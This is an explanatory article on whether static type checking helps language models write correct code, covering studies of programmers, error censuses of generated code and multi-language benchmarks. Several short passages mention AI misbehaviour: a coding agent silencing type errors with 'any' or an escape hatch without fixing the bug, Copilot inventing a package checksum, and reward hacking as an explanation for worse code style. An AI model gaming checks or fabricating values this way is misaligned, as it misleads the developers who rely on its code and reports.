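# Do Static Type Systems Help Language Models Write Correct Code?

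## Types, type checkers and coding agents

A type describes a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of dates. The type determines which operations make sense. A program can put a piece of text into lower case, but trying to do the same to a number is a mistake. A static type checker is a program that looks for such mistakes in code without running it. Java, Rust, Go and TypeScript come with one. Python, Ruby and JavaScript check types only while the program runs. Programmers have argued for decades over whether the earlier check is worth the trouble, and the argument now extends to code that language models write.

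Take a function that adds a charge of five to the price of a parcel if the parcel goes by express. Somebody calls it with the price in quotation marks, which makes the price a piece of text (a "string") instead of a number. In Python:

```python
def total(price, express):
    if express:
        return price + 5
    return price

total("20", False)   # runs, and returns the text "20"
total("20", True)    # stops here with a TypeError
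```

The first call runs without an error because it never reaches the addition. The second stops the program because Python can't add a number to a string. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, shows the same failure with `'2' + 2`. If no test includes an express parcel, the mistake goes unnoticed until a customer orders one.

TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. The same function, with its types written in, looks like this:

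```ts
function total(price: number, express: boolean): number {
  if (express) {
    return price + 5;
  }
  return price;
}

total("20", false);  // error 2345, before anything runs
total("20", true);   // error 2345, before anything runs
```

The checker rejects both calls without being told to, because a string is not assignable to a parameter of type number. According to *The Basics*, a page of the official TypeScript handbook, the compiler reports the error but still writes a runnable JavaScript file unless the programmer sets the noEmitOnError option. That file would run without crashing, and JavaScript would join the two values and return "205".

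### Static, dynamic and "strong"

Static and dynamic typing differ in when types are checked. In a statically typed language ("typed language" for short), a checker examines the program before it runs, and a program with a type error normally does not run. A dynamic language checks each value just before performing an operation on it. As Python's *Type system concepts* points out, every value in a running Python program has a type, and the rules for its use apply, so it is wrong to call Python "untyped", as people often do.

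"Strongly typed" is a looser term. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, applied it to any language that detects and reports an attempt to treat a value of one type as another. By that definition, Python is strongly but dynamically typed. C is statically but weakly typed, because a programmer can reinterpret an integer as a memory address. JavaScript is also weakly typed, since it turns '5' + 2 into '52' without reporting an error. *Type Safety*, a textbook chapter, uses "strongly typed" as a synonym for type-safe, meaning that certain mismatches cannot arise during execution. The abstract of the GitHub study's journal version, *A large-scale study of programming languages and code quality in GitHub* (2017), dropped the term and referred instead to allowing or disallowing "type confusion". A language may therefore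 be called strongly typed whether or not anything checks the code before it runs.

### Inference, gradual typing and escape hatches

Programmers don't have to write out every type. The TypeScript checker can determine from `let msg = "hello there!"` that `msg` is a string, which is called type inference, and it reports an error if a later line treats `msg` as a number.

Gradual typing adds optional annotations to a dynamic language and leaves the checking to a separate tool, such as mypy for Python or Sorbet for Ruby. Python's type system gives a value of unknown type the special type Any. The checker must treat an Any as having some particular but unknown type, and may report an error only if no possible type would make the operation valid, so in practice it accepts nearly every operation on an Any. If `price` in the Python function above is annotated as a number, a checker will flag both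 calls; without the annotation, it has no type to check them against. How much a gradual checker catches therefore depends on type coverage, the share of the codebase that has usable annotations.

A type system is sound if whatever the checker concludes about a value's type holds when the program runs. TypeScript's designers chose not to make it sound because they wanted to support all existing JavaScript. TypeScript's *Soundness* gives the example `("23" as any) as number`, which makes the checker treat a string as a number. The compiler removes all type annotations before the program runs, so nothing catches the mistake later.

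Escape hatches are features that silence or bypass the checker, such as TypeScript's `any` and Python's `# type: ignore` comment, which suppresses the errors on a line. They help programmers move a large JavaScript codebase to TypeScript without fixing everything at once, but they also mean that code with no reported type errors can be largely unchecked. How much the checker reports also depends on its settings. In TypeScript, `noImplicitAny` reports every variable for which inference has fallen back to `any`, and `strictNullChecks` requires code to handle values that may be missing. The TypeScript handbook compares strictness to a dial, and two projects can set it very differently.

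Even a strict and sound checker would accept the parcel function with `price - 5` in place of `price + 5`, because the function still takes a number and returns a number. Code that passes the checker is called well-typed, but it can still be wrong. To require that an express parcel cost more, a programmer needs a test or a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Dependent types, which can refer to particular values, let a programmer put parts of a specification into the types.

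### How a model writes code, and how researchers score it

A language model produces code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. After `return price +`, a model might put most of the probability on `5` and a little on `"5"`. No step in this procedure works out types. The code is well-typed when it is because training made well-typed continuations likely, and the procedure has no built-in step for removing an unlikely token once it has been picked.

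A coding agent runs a model in a loop. The model proposes an edit or a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the output to the text the model uses to generate its next step. Suppose the agent has written `total("20", true)` and then runs the TypeScript compiler. The compiler reports an error with the file name, the line number and the two types that clash. The model can then change `"20"` to `20`, or it can change the annotation on `price` to `any`, which also removes the error message. The loop continues until the tests pass, the model stops on its own, or the budget runs out.

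Researchers mostly score the result by functional correctness, which in practice means running a set of tests. The solve rate is the share of tasks on which the final code passes all of them. Two collections of short problems became standard for this, both from 2021. HumanEval, from OpenAI, has 164 hand-written Python problems; each gives the model the first line of a function and a description in English, and asks for the rest. MBPP ("Mostly Basic Python Problems"), from Google, has 974 simpler ones, each with three tests. Because generation is random, researchers often draw several answers per problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. If c out of n answers pass, the usual estimate is

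pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this comes down to c/n.

Both collections have drawbacks for studying types. They are written in Python, so the problems must be translated before Python can be compared with a typed language. Their functions are short and mostly self-contained, whereas type errors tend to occur where parts of a program interact, such as when one function passes another the wrong type of value. Incorrect code can also pass their small sets of tests.

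### Three ways in which types might help a model

Types can give a model information. A model that has to call `total` can read in the function's first line that `price` is a number and that the function returns a number, so it does not have to infer this from the body or guess it from the name. This requires no checker, only annotations in the text that the model reads, and it would help a model that writes its answer in one go. Annotations could also do harm if they are wrong or take up space that could hold something more useful.

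Types can also filter a model's output as it writes. Software can track the types in the unfinished program and block any next token that could not lead to a valid program, a technique called constrained decoding. In the call `total("20", true)`, it would block the comma after `"20"`, because the comma would end the first argument as a string where a number is required. It would have to allow the quotation marks, because the model could still write `"20".length`, which is a number.

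The remaining route is feedback, in which the checker runs on the model's finished draft and the error messages go back to the model for another attempt. Coding agents already work this way. Type errors may add little if the agent also has a thorough set of tests, but they may be its only feedback if it has none.

These routes need different experiments. A comparison between Python and TypeScript does not separate the effect of information from that of feedback, or either effect from the languages' other differences, including how much of each was in the model's training data.

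### The evidence on human programmers

Researchers had the same difficulty when studying people, and the best experiments tried to hold everything but the types constant. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) recruited 36 volunteers, 30 of them students, and 33 finished. Each solved nine tasks twice, once in Java and once in Groovy, a dynamic language so similar to Java that the researchers could use it as Java without type annotations. Half began with Java and the other half with Groovy. The researchers renamed everything in the program between the two rounds so that people wouldn't recognise the tasks. A small video game of about 1,300 lines, for example, was made to look like an e-mail client. Participants had no documentation, and the researchers measured how long they took to get all the tests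 to pass.

| Task | Java, median seconds | Groovy, median seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and use 2 unfamiliar classes | 480 | 575 | Java faster |
| Find and use 4 | 567 | 562 | No clear difference |
| Find and use 6 | 711 | 1,010 | Java faster |
| Find and use 8 | 716 | 880 | Java faster |
| Find and use 12 | 671 | 1,046 | Java faster |
| Fix a type error | 197 | 813 | Java faster |
| Fix a type error far from where it surfaces | 116 | 750 | Java faster |
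| Fix a semantic error (wrong object used) | 1,015 | 639 | No clear difference |
| Fix a semantic error (missing call) | 293 | 282 | No clear difference |

Static types helped people navigate undocumented code and fix type errors, which took four to six times as long to fix in Groovy as in Java. Types did not reliably help with semantic errors, where the code is well-typed but does the wrong thing. People were much slower in Java on one of the semantic-error tasks, but this is weak evidence against types because people were faster in whichever language they used second, so practice outweighed any effect of the types.

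The conditions favoured types, because Hanenberg and colleagues had changed variable names in both versions so that they gave no hint of types, and had kept loops and recursion out of the tasks. Dan Luu, who went through the studies one by one in *Literature review on the benefits of static types*, called the result an unusually hostile environment for finding bugs. He noted that on all but two tasks, both involving type errors, programmers differed from one another more than the languages did. Overall, Luu concluded that most studies find small effects or none. Other experiments support this. In an earlier one by Hanenberg, 49 people spent an average of 27 hours on a scanner and a parser (the parts of a compiler that split up and structure its input). Work on the scanner was faster in the dynamic language, and there was no significant difference for the parser.

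Two smaller experiments nearly separate the effect of type information from the effect of type checking. In 1998, Prechelt and Tichy gave 34 programmers two versions of C. Programmers could read the types in both versions, but only one checked the arguments of function calls. Checking saved significant time on one of the two tasks. In a later experiment with 20 participants, summarised in Luu's review, developers worked faster when the code included type names that nothing checked, but a single wrong name slowed them down measurably compared with having no names. This hints that annotations help by themselves, and that checkers are useful partly because they keep annotations correct.

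Repositories offered far more data and much less control. Ray and colleagues collected 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits (recorded changes), and counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix". They then fitted a regression for the expected number of bug-fixing commits, μ, in each project and language:

log μ = β₀ + β₁ log(commits) + β₂ log(age) + β₃ log(size) + β₄ log(developers) + β(language)

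The last term measures how far a language departs from the average after controlling for the other terms. It was 0.23 for C++ and −0.23 for Haskell, a typed functional language. For every four bug-fixing commits in an average language, C++ would have about five and Haskell about three. Statically typed functional languages did somewhat better than dynamically typed ones. But language accounted for less than one per cent of the variation the analysis measured, and according to the abstract, even this might reflect the kind of person who picks such languages.

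TypeScript had the best coefficient of any language, −0.43, because Ray's team had counted translation files as TypeScript code. The three projects listed as the top TypeScript projects, bitcoin, litecoin and qBittorrent, are written in C++, but their translation files also end in .ts. After the team removed the mislabelled files, TypeScript's coefficient in the 2017 version was +0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

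Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*. They had independent developers check the bug labels and estimated that 36 per cent of the commits labelled as bug fixes did not fix bugs. After they corrected for mislabelling, duplicates and the number of languages tested at once, four of the original eleven associations remained. C++ was associated with more bugs, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby with fewer. Clojure and Ruby are dynamically typed, while Haskell and C++ are statically typed, so the remaining associations show no pattern for or against static types.

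Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, answered that the reanalysis had largely replicated their results and that its correction for multiple tests was too severe. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019), in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, replied that a milder correction changes the outcome for only one language, and that even C++ and Clojure, at the two extremes, are mostly indistinguishable in practice. They also cited a check on two of the projects, in which only 5 per cent of the bugs were related to the language. Other bugs, such as a wrong port number, can occur in any language. The two sides are close on the size of the effect, since Ray and co-authors grant that it is small and may be absent. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, a 2021 reanalysis, found that the influence of a language varied so much with the circumstances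 of the project that these data give no simple, general answer to which languages are more prone to defects.

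## Which mistakes in generated code a type checker can catch

A type checker reports a mistake only if it makes a value clash with its declared or inferred type. Several mistakes that language models often make do this. In the TypeScript below, a parcel may or may not carry a note, and somebody has just added a third parameter, the country, to the `total` function. The checker rejects all of the last four lines. (`declare` tells it that something exists without defining it.)

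```ts
type Parcel = { price: number; note?: string };
declare const parcel: Parcel;
declare function total(price: number, express: boolean, country: string): number;

"fragile".capitalize();     // invented method: Python strings have it, these don't
total(true, 20, "Norway");  // wrong arguments: the first two are swapped
parcel.note.length;         // forgotten null case: there may be no note
total(20, true);            // missed call site: written before country was added
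```

The checker catches these mistakes only under certain conditions. If both swapped arguments were numbers, it would accept the call. It reports the missing note only with `strictNullChecks` on, and the standard Java compiler accepts the equivalent line under any settings. It finds outdated calls when the number or types of the parameters change. But if a programmer switches `price` from pounds to pence, every old call still passes the checker with a price that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

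Other mistakes don't cause type errors. The function below should find the lowest price. It is well-typed, but its loop stops one step early and skips the last price.

```ts
function cheapest(prices: number[]): number {
  let best = prices[0];
  for (let i = 1; i < prices.length - 1; i++) {   // off by one
    if (prices[i] < best) best = prices[i];
  }
  return best;
}
```

A wrong algorithm can still pass a type checker. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, describes a task in which two people take turns picking dishes. Each dish is worth A points to one person and B to the other, and each person wants to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. They should pick the dishes with the highest A + B first, because taking a dish earns its value and denies the other person theirs. The model sorted the dishes by A − B instead, and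 a type checker would not catch this mistake because both expressions are numbers.

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misread requirement: a developer had to correct code from GitHub's assistant Copilot that sorted the options in a poll alphabetically "for no reason". A type checker would not catch this mistake, because the options are a list of strings whether or not they are sorted.

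Tufano's team studied what goes wrong when developers use AI tools in their own projects. They collected 230 GitHub commits in which developers were fixing a problem they blamed on an AI tool, 453 exchanges from shared ChatGPT conversations, and 185 passages from interviews with 20 people who code with AI. The team did not sort the mistakes by whether a type checker can catch them, but the answer is fairly clear for most of the large categories.

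| Mistake | Instances | Would an ordinary type checker report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or strategy | 71 | No |
| Function or attribute that does not exist | 68 | Yes |
| Missed edge case | 44 | Only if a value may be missing |
| Incomplete feature | 44 | Rarely |
| Existing function, but the wrong one | 36 | Only if the types differ |
| Wrong parameters | 32 | Only if the types differ |
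| Type error | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong condition | 15 | No |

The entries for wrong functions and parameters include many that a type checker would miss. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, but in that library 20 stands for the letter T. In a commit, Copilot updated a library's version number and made up the matching checksum, which had the same type as the real one, a string.

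The counts are rough, because two people labelling the same item independently agreed on a specific label less than half the time, for both commits and conversations. The data also include only mistakes that somebody noticed and wrote about. Wrong algorithms appeared 54 times in conversations but only 7 times in commits, probably because developers rarely commit code that visibly takes the wrong approach. Type errors may be undercounted too, since a developer who runs a compiler can fix them without telling anyone.

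### The 94 per cent figure

People who argue that AI favours typed languages often cite a statistic that 94 per cent of compilation errors in generated code are type errors. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) reported the figure in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* to show the need for a system they had built to enforce types during generation. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The models wrote TypeScript solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems, translated Python solutions into TypeScript, and repaired programs that did not compile. On average, 6 per cent of the compilation errors were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. The rest were failed type checks, which include uses of undeclared names.

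The 94 per cent figure is the share of compilation errors that were type errors, and most of the programs compiled. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, the compiler rejected 540 of their 6,120 programs, or 9 per cent. Of those, 48 had syntax errors and 492 had type errors. Type errors therefore made up 91 per cent of the compilation errors in this task (94 per cent is the average over the paper's tasks), but they affected only 8 per cent of all the programs. Based on the published solve rates, about 2,500 of the programs were wrong, so type errors account for roughly one failure in five. Most of the other incorrect programs compiled but failed the tests.

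The share of compilation errors that are type errors also does not show how good a model is. On HumanEval, type errors made up 100 per cent of compilation errors for Qwen2.5 32B, which made no syntax errors, and 83 per cent for CodeLlama 34B. Yet Qwen's programs failed to compile 17 times in 636 attempts and CodeLlama's 86 times, and Qwen solved 80 per cent of the tasks, compared with 41 per cent for CodeLlama. As a model learns a language's syntax, the share can rise even if the number of type errors falls.

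Some of the rejected programs may have been correct. Mündler and colleagues give the example of a function that starts with an empty list and adds numbers to it one by one. TypeScript inferred that the list could never hold anything, so it rejected the first addition. They describe this as a known limitation of the compiler. The same code runs without trouble in JavaScript.

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, by Cassidy Williams, brought the figure to a wide audience. Williams quoted it correctly, then asked readers to imagine the improvement "if 94% of your failures went away". The passage is partly a joke, but it applies a figure for compilation errors to failures of every kind. Even if fixing the type errors had made every affected program correct, about four fifths of the failures in Mündler's experiment would have remained. GitHub also has a stake in the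 matter because it sells Copilot and its parent company, Microsoft, develops TypeScript.

InfoQ (2026) took the number second-hand from Visual Studio Magazine and cited it as research support for the idea that types give AI "clear guardrails". GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* is more careful and advises using types to narrow down the valid programs, but not as the main sign that code is correct.

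### A census of compilation and runtime errors

*Unreliable in Practice* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) counts errors in many more programs and covers more languages. Seven models attempted the 1,651 contest problems from PROBE in C, C++, Java and Rust, five times per problem in each language. The researchers collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile (52,669) or crashed in at least one test (34,057). GPT-4.1-mini, one of the seven models, then sorted the errors by cause. Two experts labelled 600 programs by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs exactly in 81 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

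The main causes of compilation errors, for models asked directly for a solution, were these:

| Compilation error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Missing import | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Field or method that does not exist | 3.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
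| No public class | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Ownership or lifetime error | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Unmet requirement on a type | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Number of errors | 6,706 | 6,850 | 3,611 | 12,942 |

Across the four languages, a third of the errors were type mismatches, such as a Java program that combined an ordinary integer with a BigInteger. Almost as many were missing imports. C and C++ programs have to import nearly everything they use, even the functions for printing, while Java and Rust make common functions available automatically.

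A compilation error doesn't always mean that the compiler has caught a bug. The Java programs without a public class broke a rule that Python doesn't have, and the same logic might have worked in Python. An ownership error means that a program breaks Rust's rules about which part of it may use a piece of memory. Those rules prevent serious bugs, but they also exclude some harmless programs.

The models differed even more than the languages did. In C++, 532 of the 571 errors by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were missing imports, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b made one such error. gpt-oss-120b made 30 type clashes and Qwen2.5 14B made 569, although type clashes were a larger share of gpt-oss-120b's errors (29 per cent, against 23 per cent for Qwen). Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a version specialised for code, made about 60 per cent fewer compilation errors than the general model, with a similar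 mix of errors. Type clashes rose from 29 per cent of errors on the easiest problems to 34 per cent on the hardest, while the share of missing imports fell from 39 to 26 per cent.

All the programs that crashed had already passed their language's type checker. With the direct prompt, 41 per cent of the crashes came from reading or writing past the end of a list or other structure, which off-by-one mistakes often cause. Another 20 per cent were numeric overflows, where a result is too large for its type, and 17 per cent came from wrong assumptions about the input format.

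Overflows accounted for 44 per cent of the crashes in Rust and about 5 per cent or less in each of the other languages. Rust programs built in debug mode stop when a number overflows, while C, C++ and Java programs usually carry on with a wrong result. The models may have made the same mistake just as often in those languages without it appearing in the census.

Null pointer errors, in which a program uses a value that isn't there, caused 140 crashes in Java, 65 in C, 42 in C++ and 2 in Rust. In Rust, a value that may be missing has a different type from one that is always present, so the compiler can make the programmer handle both cases.

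Nogueira and co-authors left out programs that finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time, because sorting these by cause means judging what each program was supposed to do. The census therefore can't show what share of all failures a type checker would catch. PROBE, which supplied most of the programs, does record these outcomes. The table gives them as percentages of all test runs, counting a program that doesn't compile as failing every test.

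| Model and language | Passed | Wrong output | Timed out | Crashed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Python | 70 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, C++ | 68 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rust | 67 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Python | 38 | 34 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Rust | 24 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 42 |

GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the six models in PROBE, produced wrong outputs about eight times as often as compilation failures in C++ and more than three times as often in Rust. For Qwen2.5 14B in Rust, failing to compile was the most common outcome. In Python, a type checker would mainly have helped with crashes, which made up at most 2 per cent of test runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 17 per cent for Qwen. In the sample of failures that Nogueira and colleagues read, many of the Python crashes came from missing imports and misplaced variables, which a compiler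 would have reported in the other languages.

### Larger programs and unfamiliar languages

Contest problems are self-contained, and none of the models in the census is among the strongest of 2026. Type errors may matter more when a model has to fit code into an existing project. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) gives some evidence for this. In the study, seven models, including GPT-5, filled in Python classes from a skeleton of method names and parameters. Some classes were written for the ClassEval benchmark, and others came from real projects on GitHub.

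On ClassEval, 72 per cent of the errors were failed assertions, meaning the code ran and gave a wrong answer. AttributeErrors (the object has no such field or method) and TypeErrors together made up only 4 per cent of the errors on ClassEval, but about 70 per cent on the real classes. None of the roughly 25,700 errors in the study was a syntax error.

Type checkers are designed to detect these kinds of error, but 70 per cent overestimates how much a checker would fix. A Python checker could have predicted these errors only where it could determine the types involved. A crash also ends a test before it reaches the assertion, so some of these classes probably contained wrong logic as well. Tests had also already exposed all of these errors.

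Type errors also persist in languages a model has seen little of. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a recent language with little training data. With a grammar summary in the prompt, 34 to 42 per cent of the failures came from calling library functions that do not exist or writing calls in the wrong form. About 16 per cent came from wrong types or from changing a value declared fixed.

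Current agents seem to lose little time to type errors in familiar languages. *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (Nazarova, 2026) reports on agents at Evil Martians, a software consultancy.

### How much a checker could add

Suppose an agent writes a program, runs whatever tests it has, and repairs what they expose. Adding a type checker changes the outcome only if the program contains an error that the checker would report, the tests miss that error, and the program is correct after the repair. The gain in solve rate is therefore

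gain = p × m × r,

where p is the share of programs with a type-detectable error, m is the chance that the agent's tests miss such an error, and r is the chance that the program is correct once the agent has repaired it.

If p is 8 per cent, as in Mündler's experiment, 80 of every 1,000 programs have a type error. An agent with no tests will miss all 80. If a checker reports them and half of the programs are correct after the repair, the agent solves 40 more tasks, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the agent also has a good test suite that exposes nine in ten of these errors, it will find 72 without the checker, and the checker adds the other 8. Half of those programs are correct after the repair, so the checker's gain is 4 tasks, or 0.4 percentage points.

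The table repeats the calculation for two other cases. Apart from the 8 per cent, all the inputs are made up for illustration.

| Case | p | r | Gain with no tests (m = 1) | Gain with good tests (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model, short problems | 8% | 0.5 | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| Stronger model, short problems | 2% | 0.7 | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |
| Change affecting many files | 20% | 0.7 | 14 points | 1.4 points |

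In Mündler's experiment the models had no tests to run, so m was 1. Of the 1,020 programs Google's Gemma 2 27B generated, 35 failed to compile, and 17 of those 35 came out correct when the software enforced the types. So p was 3.4 per cent and r was 0.49. The product of m, p and r is 1.7 points, which is close to the gains the researchers measured on the two benchmarks.

On contest problems, r was much lower. Nogueira and colleagues gave the models up to two rounds of error messages, and only 8 per cent of the programs with incompatible types ended up passing all the tests. In another 59 per cent, the type error disappeared but the program still failed. Programs with type errors tended to have other mistakes too. With r at 0.08, the 4 points in the first row fall to 0.6. An agent can also use an escape hatch to suppress the error message without fixing the mistake.

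Each factor has to describe the programs that remain after the earlier factors are applied. A test suite that exposes 90 per cent of all bugs may catch nearly every call to an invented method, because the program crashes when it reaches one, but still miss a forgotten null case in code that seldom runs. The value of r should likewise come from the errors that tests miss, because they may be easier or harder to repair than the rest.

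The formula covers only errors that the checker finds after the tests miss them. It leaves out any help that annotations give the model as it writes, and the time lost to false alarms. It also assumes that an agent repairs an error equally well from a failed test and from a type error, although the type error may point to the cause more directly.

The value of m depends on which tests the agent can run. In some experiments, the agent can run the same tests that determine its score. Any type error that would lower the score then shows up as a failed test, so m is zero and the formula gives no gain, however many type errors the agent makes.

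## Typed and untyped languages on short programming problems

Researchers can test whether types help by giving a model the same problems in several languages and scoring every answer with the same tests. If a model solves 70 per cent of the problems in Java and 60 per cent in Python, the difference could come from types, but it could also come from the languages' libraries, their syntax or how much of their code the model saw during training.

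### Setting one problem in many languages

The design goes back to MultiPL-E, which Federico Cassano and colleagues released in 2022. They translated the function headers and tests from the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP into other languages, 18 by the count in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The model then had to write the function body. Translation can change how much information the model gets. For example, the Python header `def cheapest(prices)` doesn't specify the type of `prices`, while the TypeScript header `function cheapest(prices: number[]): number` declares it as a list of numbers.

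*A Comparative Study of Code Generation using ChatGPT 3.5* (2023) tested whether the model's programs compiled and ran in ten languages. ChatGPT did better in high-level dynamic languages, such as Python and Ruby, than in C, C++ and Go. Among the high-level languages, it did better on average in those it had seen more of in training, an early hint that training data affects performance. The model is now several generations old, so the result is only of historical interest.

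Newer comparisons often use LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Its maintainers keep adding problems and record their dates, so researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training. LiveCodeBench tests only Python, but many of its problems ask for a program that reads text, such as "5 2", and prints text, such as "10". These tests work in any language. The model gets no function header in these problems, so it has to work out all the types itself.

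Most of these benchmarks allow one attempt and don't let the model run anything, so it can't use compiler errors to fix its code. Writing out types might help a model keep track of its own program, but the type checker can only lower the score, by rejecting programs that would have passed the tests.

### Large gaps among typed languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) converted LiveCodeBench to 12 languages and tested 24 open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of four models solved at the first attempt, averaged over ten runs. The problems date from February to May 2025.

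| Language | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 235B Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python (dynamic) | 71 | 74 | 66 | 64 |
| Ruby (dynamic) | 70 | 49 | 62 | 18 |
| JavaScript (dynamic) | 71 | 67 | 65 | 11 |
| TypeScript (typed) | 70 | 63 | 59 | 11 |
| Java (typed) | 70 | 74 | 68 | 41 |
| Go (typed) | 70 | 57 | 55 | 12 |
| Rust (typed) | 71 | 48 | 63 | 3 |
| Scala (typed) | 54 | 58 | 62 | 6 |

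The averages don't match Ivanova and colleagues' description of weaker results in "statically typed or less prevalent languages". Python came first with 48 per cent, followed by two statically typed languages, Java and C++, with about 44. The dynamic languages Ruby, PHP and JavaScript scored 33 to 39 per cent, as did Go, Rust, Kotlin, C# and TypeScript, and Scala came last.

Scores can vary widely even among typed languages, which shows how much their other differences matter. OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which had no explicit training in multiple languages, solved 41 per cent of the problems in Java and 3 per cent in Rust. Both languages have a type checker, so having one can't explain the gap. The model also did badly in JavaScript, which has none. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b scored 70 or 71 per cent in seven of the eight languages in the table. For a model that knows all of them well, types seem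 to make little difference on problems of this size.

The test setup can also affect the results. gpt-oss-120b did much worse in Scala (54 per cent) and C# (57 per cent) than in the other languages. Ivanova's team compiled the Scala programs with version 2.11.8, which dates from 2016, and the C# programs with Mono, an older alternative to Microsoft's own tools. Some programs may have failed only because they used newer features that these tools did not support.

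JavaScript and TypeScript are the closest pair in the benchmark, since they share their syntax and libraries. Nineteen of the 24 models scored higher in JavaScript, though often by less than the variation between runs. The average lead was 1.7 points, excluding Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which solved 6 per cent of the problems in JavaScript and 29 per cent in TypeScript. That model probably had a specific problem in JavaScript, such as reading the input. The small lead may have nothing to do with type errors, because Deno, the software that ran the TypeScript programs, skips type checking unless the user asks for it.

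### Haskell, OCaml and Scala

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with functional languages, in which programmers mostly combine functions that return new values instead of giving commands that change existing ones. Haskell and OCaml are built around this style, while Scala mixes it with Java's style. The researchers collected 721 LeetCode problems and gave three generations of OpenAI models one attempt at each, with Java as the baseline. LeetCode has no starting code for Haskell or OCaml, so they wrote a program to turn its Python headers into typed ones. They turned off GPT-5's reasoning to make the comparison with the older models fairer.

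| Model | Outcome | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Passed all tests | 14% | 9% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | Did not compile | 26% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Passed all tests | 27% | 36% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | Did not compile | 21% | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Passed all tests | 42% | 52% | 58% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Did not compile | 24% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

All four languages are statically typed, yet GPT-5 solved 19 percentage points fewer problems in Haskell than in Java. Its compilation failure rate was 20 points higher in Haskell, which is enough to account for the whole gap. The same is true of OCaml, where both differences were 9 points. Lang and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little Haskell and OCaml. Haskell's type system is also more demanding than Java's, and the scores can't separate the two explanations. But OCaml's compilation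 failure rate fell from 43 to 14 per cent over three generations of models, although its type rules barely changed, so better models can learn to satisfy them.

Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, tested nine models on OCaml coursework from McGill University. The best models did well on about 74 per cent of the homework. That is below typical scores on introductory Python and Java problems, but Zhang and colleagues also graded the quality of the solutions and set several tasks at once. They write that differences in benchmarks and training make it impossible to draw strict conclusions across languages.

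Lang's team also ran style checkers on the solutions that passed the tests, and called a solution "clean" if the checkers reported no issues. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of clean solutions fell from 77 to 57 per cent in Scala, from 61 to 44 per cent in OCaml and from 63 to 51 per cent in Java. In Haskell it barely changed, going from 46 to 45 per cent. The most common issue in Scala was the use of the `return` statement, which is normal in Java but which Scala programmers avoid.

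Lang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. A simpler possible explanation is program length. GPT-5 solved more problems, probably including harder ones that need longer programs, and a longer program has more code that can trigger complaints. Many of the complaints were also trivial, such as those about unnecessary brackets. Some of the Haskell warnings are more relevant to types. The compiler warned about functions that handled only some of the forms their input could take. Such a function is well-typed in Haskell but crashes if it receives one of the other forms.

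### Elixir's high score on AutoCodeBench

In *AutoCodeBench*, a benchmark from Tencent (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on scored highest in Elixir, a dynamically typed functional language. It solved 80.3 per cent of the Elixir problems and 40.3 per cent of the Python ones, and averaged 52.4 per cent over 20 languages. Taken at face value, the Elixir score suggests that a language can suit models very well without static types, though the next two languages, C# (74.9 per cent) and Kotlin (72.5 per cent), are statically typed, and the lowest score was in PHP, another dynamic language.

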